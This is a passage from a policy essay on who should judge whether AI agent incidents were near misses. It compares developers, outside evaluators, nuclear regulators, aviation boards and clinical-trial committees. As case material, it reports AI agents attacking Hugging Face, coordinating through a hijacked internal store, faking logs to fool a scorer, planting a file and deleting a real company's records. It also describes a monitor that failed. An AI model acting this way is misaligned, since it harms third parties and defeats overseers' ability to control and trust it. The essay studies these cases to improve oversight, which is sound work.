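Two analysts can follow the same rerun plan and still disagree about whether a simulated storage service behaves like the real one, so an adjudicator has to make the final decision. The adjudicator could be the developer, an evaluator the developer invites, a regulator, a standing board of experts or an accident investigation agency.

An adjudicator needs access to the evidence and enough expertise to understand it. It should have nothing to gain from the answer, work fast enough to help before the next event, and be able to make a reluctant company cooperate. No candidate does well on all of these.

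### The developer

No outsider could have carried out the search behind Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins during hacking exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had used an AI agent to save time in scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

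Anthropic then graded the models' conduct in the first three incidents on a colour scale from red to green, which it calls subjective. Claude Mythos 5 got red for ignoring strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 got green on a similar question because it recognized that its target was a real company, although it wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It got yellow for not checking whether it had permission and for showing too little concern about the effects. The grades measure conduct rather than damage, but the company whose user data Opus 4.7 downloaded and whose records it deleted might have graded the model more harshly.

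The assessment also contains counterfactual judgments. The models had been running without their usual safeguards, so Anthropic tested whether those safeguards would have stopped them. Its filters for hacking requests would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the situation as not real. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that failure and for replacing its lenient July verdict with a harsher one. But a less candid company could use the favourable results to classify a similar event as harmless.

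OpenAI's record before the Hugging Face attack is less encouraging. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in a hacking test. Staff worked out that the agents were using an internal software store to pass messages to each other and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack that ended at Hugging Face began the next day.

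The June episode looks like a near miss that went unrecognized. The people who judged it had the logs, the expertise and the power to stop the test, so better access would not have helped them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. A rule that sent such an alert to a second reader, even inside the company, might have brought it to their attention.

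### An evaluator the developer invites

On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack together with Redwood Research. Its report came out on 26 August, which is fast for an outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later gave them 1,196, selected by whether an agent had used the message board. They revised their report substantially as they received more evidence.

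They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 of computing credits for the analysis. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it doesn't need fees from AI companies, though it does need their permission.

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI added one of them, whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how well the company's safeguards worked, how it had handled the incident, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also left out whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm in other circumstances. That is very close to the question of whether a near miss would have caused harm, so the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far did not address it.

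The report says that at about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, since they don't appear to have run out of budget. Hugging Face didn't lock out the remaining agents until the next day. Someone ought to explain the 01:30 stop, because until its cause is known, nobody can properly estimate whether the agents would otherwise have reached their goal. The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves.

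OpenAI published its own account the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand. The two reports differ on motive. According to OpenAI, the agents thought Hugging Face might hold material that would help with their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to fool the automatic scorer.

The difference could affect whether the incident is reportable. Looking for answers is cheating, but fooling a scorer and faking logs is closer to deception, the one category in California's law that doesn't require harm. However, when the agents wrote about faking their logs, they only discussed tricking the scorer, not people, so a lawyer could argue that a model doesn't deceive its developer by fooling a program. The law would also exclude the incident if the test was designed to elicit deception. Anyone deciding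 that would want to read the exact prompt, which OpenAI's report leaves out, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's account is more alarming on another point. Agents tried to replace a trusted file with a version that would have given them control of a test machine. OpenAI confirmed that the replacement had worked and that a machine starting up afterwards could have loaded the planted file, though it found no sign that any machine did. Wijk and colleagues describe what seems to be the same effort, but they never saw the agents succeed in getting the planted version served. OpenAI could inspect its own servers, while the investigators had mainly transcripts and messages. An outside adjudicator with the investigators' access could easily have classified this near miss as a failed attempt.

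Still, the public learned a great deal from the investigation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had put the number at one or two. Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own four incidents. The eight-week agreement can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. But those terms, too, were Anthropic's choice, and the next company may offer less.

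### The nuclear regulator's calculation

The NRC, America's nuclear regulator, calculates for itself, without being asked, how close an event at a power plant came to damaging the reactor core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

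The calculation takes two forms. If something happened that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the staff calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = *P*(core damage | the initiating event and the failures that accompanied it)

If equipment was broken or weakened for a while but nothing called on it, the NRC calculates the increase in the probability of core damage over that time (ΔCDP). For small probabilities this is roughly

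ΔCDP = (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

In both cases, the analysts map the observed failures onto a model of the ways a plant can reach core damage. They then use the model to calculate the chance that everything else needed for an accident would also have gone wrong.

An event is a "precursor" if the result is at least one in a million, and a "significant precursor" if it is at least one in a thousand. The precursor threshold can be higher for initiating events. If a plant's own risk from a permanent loss of its normal cooling, with all safety equipment working, exceeds one in a million, the staff use that risk as the threshold. This keeps them from spending time on events that the plant's safety equipment is there to handle.

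A threshold of one in a million is far more cautious than the 10% and 50% thresholds used earlier for cars. By the same formula, *F*/(*F* + *M*), it makes sense if missing a precursor is about a million times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio isn't unreasonable when a miss could be followed by a meltdown.

The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama is an example of a high result. It disabled much of the equipment for cooling the reactor, and workers kept the core safe with improvised repairs and backup pumps. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that no rule required the warehouse to stock the spare parts the workers used, and that one mistake could have used up the little time they had. In 1982 the NRC estimated that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39% chance of damaging the core, which is 390 times the threshold for a significant precursor. Browns Ferry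 would still have counted as harmless under a rule that required harm to be more likely than not.

The NRC also has a Significance Determination Process, which grades an operator's failings by colour. An inspector must first find that the operator did something wrong. The staff then estimate how much the failing raised the yearly chance of core damage. The finding is green if the increase is below one in a million, white if it is up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red above that. The colour determines how much extra inspection the plant gets.

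Suppose poor maintenance leaves a pump broken for 30 days. The plant's normal rate of core damage is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and without the pump it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The increase is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 30/365, or about 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. This is nearly ten times the threshold for a precursor, and the finding is white. At 31 days, the increase would be 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ and the finding would be yellow. The day the pump broke may be unknown because nobody tried to use it. So even here the classification can depend on an assumption, but the regulator makes that assumption and the operator can see it.

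The two programs overlap. In one ten-year period the NRC recorded 138 precursors and took its figures for 62% of them from the colour-coding process. That saves work, but many of the numbers the agency uses for learning then come from a process in which the operator has something to lose.

A regulator is not automatically a neutral judge, because it too can have something to lose. The NRC once had a performance goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, and it used the precursor program to check whether it had met the goal. The staff who calculated whether an event was significant were therefore also judging their own agency's performance, though they may have done so honestly.

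The analysis is also slow, except for the worst events. Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* reports that after November 2004, staff were still analysing events from the fiscal year that ended in September 2003, but were already screening events from fiscal 2005 for significant precursors.

### A standing board for near collisions

The UK Airprox Board, a panel of civil and military pilots and air traffic controllers, rates near collisions between aircraft without calculating a probability. It meets about once a month. Any pilot or controller who thinks two aircraft came close enough to compromise safety can report the incident. The board's staff collect radar recordings and accounts from both sides, and the board then discusses the causes and gives the incident one of five ratings.

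A rating of A means there was a risk of collision, and B means safety was not assured. C means there was no risk of collision, although safety was reduced. The board uses D when it has too little evidence to decide, and E when normal safety standards applied.

Suppose two light aircraft pass 30 metres apart, and neither pilot sees the other in time to turn. Only luck prevented a collision, so this is an A. If one pilot had instead seen the other aircraft from well over a kilometre away and turned early, it would probably be a C, even if the two would certainly have collided without the turn.

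A rule based on what would have happened without the intervention reverses the ranking of these cases. Under that rule, the early turn is a near miss because it prevented a collision, while the 30-metre pass is not, because there was no intervention. The board in effect judges how much margin was left and whether skill or luck preserved it. The board's approach seems better for ranking events by urgency. An AI agent that a filter stops as designed is less worrying than one that an engineer happens to notice with seconds to spare, even if both would have deleted the same backups.

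The D rating is also worth copying. Without it, an adjudicator has to label unclear events either "near miss" or "harmless", and a developer will usually prefer "harmless". A category for undecided events would let an auditor count them. If one company's share of Ds kept rising, someone could ask whether it was keeping adequate records.

The Airprox Board's members know the work because they do it, and they come from enough different organisations that no single operator can easily tilt a rating. This would be harder to arrange for frontier AI, because a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a panel of practitioners would consist largely of the developer's current and former employees and people from its competitors. The board can also only make recommendations, and it relies on others for its evidence. In British aviation, that evidence includes radar recordings that neither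 pilot controls, whereas an AI developer usually holds the only log of what its agent did.

### Investigation without blame

An accident investigation agency tries to find out why something happened so that it doesn't happen again, and leaves punishment to others. Under international aviation standards, prevention is the only purpose of an investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules. Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A pilot or manufacturer can still be sued over the same accident, but the plaintiff has to prove the case with other evidence.

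The separation makes people more willing to talk. Wei and Heim note that the NTSB's investigations have been more collaborative because it has no regulatory authority and lets outside experts and interested parties take part. Companies join partly because they want the information, and the agency gets their engineers' knowledge in return. The NTSB still writes the conclusions itself and, unlike METR, can demand evidence from an uncooperative company.

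Separating the investigator from the regulator also helps when the regulator may be part of the cause. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found that the airspace design, which is the government's responsibility, posed an intolerable risk. If the FAA had been the only investigator, it would have been judging its own work.

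The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, within about two months of the collision, and finished its investigation in early 2026. The final report contains 74 findings and 50 recommendations, but the agency cannot make anyone follow the recommendations. In February 2026 its board complained to Congress that a bill responding to the collision would leave out many of them, including a requirement for a collision-warning technology. By late March, after several weeks of meetings with the agency, legislators had revised the bill.

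The NTSB also investigates some near misses, but even an agency with full legal power depends on someone recognizing a near miss the day it happens. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet descended to about 60 feet over a taxiway at San Francisco, where four airliners were waiting, before it climbed away. Nobody secured its cockpit voice recorder before the jet flew again and recorded over the conversation.

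It would also have to be selective. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* reports 416 staff in September 2025, down from 445 the year before, to cover every form of transport. An AI agency of that size could investigate the worst cases thoroughly, but it could not classify every event in which someone stopped an agent.

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Stake in the answer | Expertise | Speed | Legal power |
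|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Everything it kept | Large | High | Days for a first answer, weeks for a careful one | Can stop its own systems |
| Invited evaluator (METR) | What the developer agrees to show | Needs future invitations | High, but few people | Four weeks | None |
| Regulator (NRC) | Can demand records | Its own reputation | Built up over years | Worst events first, others a year or more | Can order changes and impose penalties |
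| Standing board (UK Airprox Board) | Radar and accounts from both sides | Members work in the industry | High | Months | Can only recommend |
| Accident agency (NTSB) | Can demand records | Small | High, with help from companies | Two months for urgent advice, a year for a full report | Can compel evidence but not changes |

### What people propose for AI

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wants companies to report AI incidents to an independent outside body. Companies would have to report some incidents, and everyone else, including the public, could report voluntarily. The proposal draws partly on health care, where CSET found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. CSET also proposes an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

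CSET's broad idea of an independent recipient includes government agencies, oversight bodies and professional associations. A professional association that depended on developers for its funding would hardly be independent of them, even though it would be outside each company. Someone also has to decide what counts as "significant." If the developer decides, a near miss that it has ruled harmless will never reach the agency.

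Wei and Heim focus more on which kind of government body receives the reports. In the industries they studied, regulators usually handle compulsory reports, while agencies without regulatory power mostly handle learning schemes, where people can report without fear of a fine. They find that one system rarely does both jobs well and suggest governments may need several. They also warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them.

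People will describe near misses more frankly to a body that can't punish them, but such a body can't do much to a company that wrongly classifies an event as harmless. A non-regulatory body could classify the event, while a regulator penalizes only failures to report or to keep the records. Companies would then have no reason to fear government penalties for near misses they report honestly.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI can simply copy American aviation. AI developers compete in ways that discourage sharing, and unions, which help run some aviation schemes, are almost absent from the AI industry. In AI, cooperation as close as that between the FAA and the airlines could turn into regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

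Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., November 2026) gives the developer a larger role. It starts from the premise that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. California's law, SB 53, therefore trusts them to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Applied to near misses, this approach would have the developer judge whether an event would have caused harm and the state check that judgment. But the state can check only the judgments it sees, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to send it the events they judged harmless. The paper acknowledges that California still has to ensure that it gets enough information on serious incidents.

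California's early choices about triage will matter for years, in their view, and the NRC's practice would be a sensible start. State staff could quickly check every new report for signs that it belongs among the worst, and fully classify the others later. An office that classified everything in order of arrival might spend August on forms submitted by mistake while a report of stolen model weights waited.

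METR proposes that companies track incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead or review those investigations, and could run the models and analyse the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. If each took three people six days on site, as at OpenAI, one team would need 264 working days, or about a year. One team could manage that, but not the tens of thousands of incidents that a broad trigger might produce. The estimate also excludes time for the questions that the investigators at OpenAI had to leave out.

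Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in Congress in July 2026, under which the federal government would receive reports of high-risk incidents, PYMNTS reported. The Federation of American Scientists also wants Congress to create a federal reporting system, because it considers the existing public databases better suited to public accountability than to government use. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary near-miss reporting, under which the developer's initial classification would usually be final.

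### Does anyone outside know enough?

Developers can object that no outside body understands their systems well enough to overrule them. The OpenAI investigation gives this objection some support. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and they needed OpenAI's model to read most of it. The model made errors they didn't catch for some time.

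The pool of experts is also small, and people in it change jobs. Since working on Carnegie's report, one of its writers has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A government that hires such people gains expertise, but the companies it oversees can hire them back.

The usual reply is that nuclear regulators once faced the same objection and built their own models. They did, though it took time. The NRC's program began in 1979, and its first major report, published in June 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979. NRC staff later developed standardized risk models of American plants, and contractors did some of the analysis.

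The NRC still needed information from plant operators. A contractor's preliminary analysis suggested that an event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in March 1993 might be a precursor. The NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event* explains that plants had been adding safety equipment and improving their emergency procedures, and that the basic models didn't include all of these changes. The agency therefore sent the draft to the plant's operator for comment. It has since written guidance for such reviews when the calculated probability is one in 10,000 or more. The operator supplies facts that the regulator lacks, but it comments on the regulator's analysis. Under the AI laws, the company writes the analysis, and the state has no model of its own to compare it with.

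The comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor runs for decades, so a regulator has time to model it and correct mistakes in the model. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack within days of discovering what it had done, so a regulator's model of that system would have been useless three years later. Core damage is also a single, well-defined outcome, and pumps and valves have long failure records. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an agent will continue an attack after recognizing that its target is a real company.

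A regulator needs to be able to restart the developer's saved model from the right moment, in an environment the regulator trusts, and count the outcomes. It doesn't need its own theory of how a language model works. The same environments and counting rules could be used again as models are replaced. A public body could build a simulated storage service or software repository once, use it on every company's agents, and update it as real services and repositories change. The developer could then point out what was missing, as Palo Verde's operator could.

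Expertise also didn't prevent the mistakes of 2026. Anthropic knew its models better than anyone and had to withdraw its first verdict on them. OpenAI's on-call staff understood what the agents were doing in June and let the test continue. Three outsiders with six days on site found a motive that was not in OpenAI's report. Their agreement with OpenAI ruled out asking whether the agents would have gone further.

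## Running an expert panel, as clinical trials do

Large clinical trials often use an adjudication committee, a medical counterpart to the UK Airprox Board that researchers have studied much more closely. In a heart drug trial across hundreds of hospitals, doctors in one may record a heart attack where doctors in another would record chest pain. The committee, a panel of specialists from outside those hospitals, therefore classifies every event by the same written definitions.

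### From charter to verdict

A trial's organisers write the panel's rules before there are any events to judge. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018), which draws on ten years of running adjudication committees at a Swedish research centre, describes a charter that names the members and governs how they work. Definitions are a long-standing problem: bleeding has several competing ones, and a single trial may use more than one. *Study design and rationale of the Balloon-Expandable Cobalt Chromium SCUBA Stent* describes a trial comparing two artery stents, in which the committee also had to set in advance the minimum data it needed and the steps for classifying an event.

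A panel on AI near misses would state its counterfactual question in its charter, including the time horizon and the probability threshold. It would also need a rule on minimum data, because otherwise each member would guess what a missing tool log contained.

Somebody then chooses which events the committee sees. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) found that some committees review only the events that hospitals report, some also review a further selection, and some review every patient.

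A separate office collects hospital notes, heart traces, laboratory reports and scans, checks that nothing is missing, and sends the file to the reviewers. The form of the evidence can greatly affect their judgments. In one stroke trial, committee members graded patients' disability from recorded interviews. According to Godolphin and colleagues, their grades matched the hospital's 63% of the time with phone recordings and 87% with video. An AI developer that prepared its own file could leave out an awkward tool output without altering the rest, so someone else should assemble the file from the full logs.

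Next, the staff remove anything that reveals which treatment the patient received. This matters most in trials where the doctors know the treatment, such as *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, whose organisers redact each file before the committee reads it. In draft guidance reported by Clinical Leader (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration also expects the committee that classifies events to be separate from the one that monitors a trial's data, because the monitors may have seen results for each treatment.

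Most large centres have two reviewers assess each file independently, and the case is closed if they agree. Held explains that reviewers who disagree may settle the case between themselves or pass it to a meeting of senior specialists. In the aspirin trial, the committee's chair decides such cases.

*The effect of SENATOR*, a trial of software that checks older patients' prescriptions, varied the number of reviewers with the difficulty of the case. The lead doctors from its six hospitals judged whether a drug had caused each event, and none of them judged events from their own hospital. If the local doctor was confident that the drug had or had not caused the event, and a liaison officer agreed, one reviewer could confirm the answer. Doubtful events went straight to two reviewers, and up to five could be involved. This uses experts efficiently but would work badly for near misses, because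 a developer that was sure an event had been harmless would get the least checking.

The last step is to record the decision and the reasons for it. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) describe a Dutch hospital that reviews its patients' deaths. A committee there picks the cause of each preventable injury from a standard list. They add that doctors who dislike a finding often dispute the committee's judgment instead of looking at the case. Written reasons at least give them something specific to dispute. A near-miss panel should record each member's first vote and the assumption behind it, such as how quickly the driver behind would have braked.

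None of this procedure has much research behind it. Held finds no scientific evidence on the best way to organise the review.

### Whether the committee changes the result

Since hospitals classify the events anyway, researchers can analyse a trial twice, once with the hospitals' classifications and once with the committee's. The largest comparison is Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), which covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients. For each trial, the reviewers divided the treatment effect based on the hospitals' classifications by the effect based on the committee's. A ratio of 1 means both sets of classifications gave the same effect, and a ratio below 1 means the new treatment looked better with the hospitals' classifications.

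| How the trial identified events | Trials | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 47 | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.04 |
| Hospital assessors did not know the treatment | 35 | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Hospital assessors knew the treatment, but the committee's events were identified independently of them | 2 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.12 |
| Hospital assessors knew the treatment and identified the committee's events | 10 | 1.11 | 0.96 to 1.27 |

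On average, then, the committees did not change the results. The 0.76 is what we would expect if doctors who knew which treatment a patient had received were a little too hopeful about it, but it comes from only two trials, and every interval in the table includes 1. Still, the three groups differ by more than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.03). Cochrane suggests that committees may matter most when hospital assessors know which treatment was given and the risk of error is high. A developer judging its own near misses is in much the same position.

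The bottom row needs careful interpretation because a committee that sees only the events the doctors chose will miss any they left out. Its result can therefore be wrong even when it matches theirs.

Stroke trials show the same pattern. Godolphin and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of adjudication and found that every trial the studies reanalysed would have reached the same result without a committee. Pooling 14 trials gave a ratio of 1.02. Committees cost between about £2,700 and £136,000 per trial, or an average of about £2,300 for each classification they corrected. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* reports that doctors who knew the treatment got slightly different results from central reviewers on survival without the disease worsening, but not on how many patients responded.

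Godolphin and colleagues also describe simulations of how much error it would take to change a trial's result. If the errors affect both treatments equally, a 5,000-patient trial can reach the same result even with almost 65% of its events misclassified. If the errors favour one treatment, misclassifying between about 2% and 6% of patients is enough to change the result. A committee is therefore much more useful for preventing a small bias towards one treatment than for preventing errors that affect both equally.

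The reassuring averages don't apply to near misses, because a trial compares two groups and errors common to both largely cancel out. Suppose hospitals report 200 heart attacks among patients on a placebo and 160 in an equally large group on the drug. The committee rejects 10% of each, leaving 180 and 144. The drug still prevents a fifth of heart attacks, although the committee changed 36 classifications. A regulator has no second group to compare, so if a developer wrongly calls 36 near misses harmless, the regulator loses 36 reports.

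### Sending only the suspected events

It seems sensible to save the experts' time by having hospitals send the committee only the events they suspect are real. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, show why this can make the results worse. An event counts only if both the hospital and the committee say yes, so either can lose it. If their errors are independent, the share of real events missed is

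*h* + *c* − *hc*

where *h* is the share the hospital misses and *c* the share the committee misses. This is never lower than the committee's own rate. Kahan and colleagues see a contradiction in the arrangement, since it assumes that hospitals can't be trusted to say that an event happened but can be trusted to say that it didn't.

They suggest that hospitals send the panel every event except those they can definitely rule out. For AI, suppose agents produce 10,000 events in which something intervened, of which 1,000 are near misses. A panel misses 10% of near misses and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless events. The developer, using its own judgment, flags 700 of the near misses and 900 harmless events. If it withholds only the events it is sure are harmless, it passes on 980 near misses and 4,500 harmless events to the panel. As in the earlier example, a miss is nine times as bad as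 a false alarm.

| What the panel sees | Files to read | Near misses missed | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Events the developer suspects | 1,600 | 370 | 45 | 3,375 |
| All but the certainly harmless | 5,480 | 118 | 225 | 1,287 |

Sending the panel only suspected near misses saves the most reading but does by far the most damage. The broader rule does slightly better than showing the panel everything, because the developer removes some events that the panel would have wrongly flagged. But it works only if the developer can recognise a harmless event and interprets "certainly" strictly. Kahan and colleagues state the first condition explicitly. They don't need the second, because they assume that assessors have no reason to prefer either answer.

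### Three votes and shared mistakes

A panel can also reduce error by voting. Suppose three assessors each classify 20% of events wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If assessors err independently, a majority vote among them is wrong less often than a single assessor. In the example that Kahan and colleagues use, assessors each err 10% of the time, and the majority of three errs 2.8% of the time. If each assessor instead errs 20% of the time, using three roughly halves the error rate, to 10.4%. Five assessors would lower it to 5.8%, and seven to 3.3%.

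Assessors have similar training and read the same file, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one file in ten contains a convincing but wrong simulation that fools everybody, and each assessor errs independently on a ninth of the other files. Each assessor is then wrong 20% of the time, and the majority of a three-person panel is wrong 13.1% of the time. Adding assessors can't bring the panel's error rate below 10%, because everyone gets the misleading files wrong.

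Kahan and colleagues simulated trials and found that adding assessors helped much less when the assessors' answers were highly correlated. Each assessor had a 20% error rate. Going from one assessor to three raised a trial's power, its chance of detecting a treatment effect that exists, from 40.1% to 55.9% when their answers were only weakly correlated, but from 39.6% to just 39.7% when they were highly correlated. The paper concludes that there is generally little to gain from having more than three assessors.

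This is a reason to choose near-miss panelists who will make different mistakes. Three engineers who all learned to trust the same simulator improve the panel's vote little more than one would. A human factors specialist who has watched distracted drivers may judge software less well than any of them but still improve the vote.

Members can also influence each other. Kahan and colleagues point out that discussion may help a group reach the right answer, but that a dominant member can sway the others until several votes reflect one person's opinion. The organisers can see which is happening if they collect votes before the discussion and keep them.

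Kahan and colleagues find that using one hospital assessor and two central ones works well in a range of conditions when nobody knows which kind is more accurate. Their result assumes that errors don't favour either side, so it doesn't justify giving one vote in three to a developer with a stake in the answer. Such a developer would be better as a witness who can explain the logs but has no vote.

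### Would the patient have lived?

Clinical trial committees mostly decide what happened. A heart attack leaves traces in the blood, so a better-trained reviewer can find evidence that the first doctor missed. A near-miss panel has no such traces to examine, because it has to decide what would have happened.

Committees agree with hospitals less often about whether a treatment caused harm than about why a patient died. Godolphin and colleagues report that the two agreed on the cause of death in 88% of cases in one stroke trial and 92% in another. In a third trial, they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event. Part of the gap is due to the number of possible answers, which was five for causality and only two or three for the cause of death.

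Doctors who review whether a hospital death was preventable answer a question much closer to the near-miss one. They imagine the patient had received proper care and judge whether the patient would have survived. Their record is poor, and measuring how poor requires a statistic that accounts for agreement by chance.

If two reviewers each label 5% of events as near misses, choosing at random, they will agree on 90.5% of events, nearly always because both said "harmless". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

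κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The random reviewers score 0.

Klein and colleagues had their hospital's committee review 50 old records again without seeing its earlier answers. For each record, the committee first had to decide whether medical care had injured the patient. It found no injury both times in 19 records and an injury both times in 22, so its answers matched in 41 of 50, or 82%. Chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64.

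The committee then judged whether the injuries were potentially preventable. It gave the same answer both times for 15 of the 23 injuries that could be compared, or 65%. Chance alone would have produced 49% agreement, so kappa was 0.32. When a different specialist examined and presented the case the second time, kappa on preventability was 0.03, though this comes from very few cases. The same doctors in the same hospital could largely reproduce their view of what had happened, but not of what would have prevented it. Klein and colleagues suspect the cause is the lack of a clear definition of "preventable".

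The best-known study of this problem is a 2001 paper by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, subtitled "Preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". Physicians completed 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that the reviewers thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that 6% were probably or definitely preventable. After allowing for disagreement between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three months in good health with optimal care. The three figures for the same deaths differed widely depending on whether the standard was "could" or "probably would" have been prevented, and on how long the patient had to survive.

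Nearly every time one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the others who had read the file disagreed. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the American data and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the deaths. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from inconsistency. For a set of 191 British deaths, the reliability was 0.27. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original analysis had put the American figure at 0.34.

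Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability *r*, reaching a reliability of *R* takes

*n* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

independent reviews. With *r* at 0.25, reaching 0.8 takes 12 reviews of one death. The 2019 review, which covers 23 studies, found kappas for preventable deaths between 0.10 and 0.50, and estimated that a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a case before using it to justify sanctions. A panel of three falls well short of that.

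Unreliable reviewers also produce too many extreme verdicts. In both countries, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of individual reviews. Once Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the inconsistency between reviewers, fewer than 1% of deaths remained in those categories. If near misses are rare among the events a panel sees, many that a single member identifies will be errors caused by the same inconsistency.

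Reviewers agree only slightly more in larger reviews. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, had doctors review 3,400 deaths in England and judge whether each was more likely than not to have been avoidable. They trained the doctors for a day, gave them a structured form and had an experienced reviewer discuss every possibly avoidable death with them. When two doctors reviewed the same 486 cases, kappa was 0.45.

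Discussion helps reviewers agree with each other but doesn't make their answer much more repeatable. *Mortality review as a tool to assess the contribution of healthcare-associated infections* reports a European study of whether hospital infections had contributed to deaths. Reviewers initially agreed on 76% of cases and reached consensus on 93% after discussion. But Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer in which different pairs of reviewers discussed the same cases. Discussion raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40, so another pair might well have settled on a different answer.

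Reviewers may agree more when asked a narrower question. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 mishaps and agreed more than chance would predict on the role better monitoring would have played in preventing them. That question concerns one change, whereas "optimal care" could mean almost anything. Still, with so many reviewers, even weak agreement would be distinguishable from chance.

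### Two objections to asking at all

Lucian Leape criticized Hayward and Hofer's study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He had co-written the Institute of Medicine report whose death toll they had challenged. He objected that their estimate that 6% of deaths were preventable amounted to about seven patients, and that many of the deaths had only one review. He also suspected that many reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to find fewer fatal errors, because most doctors did not want to believe the high figures from the Medical Practice Study, an earlier review he had worked on.

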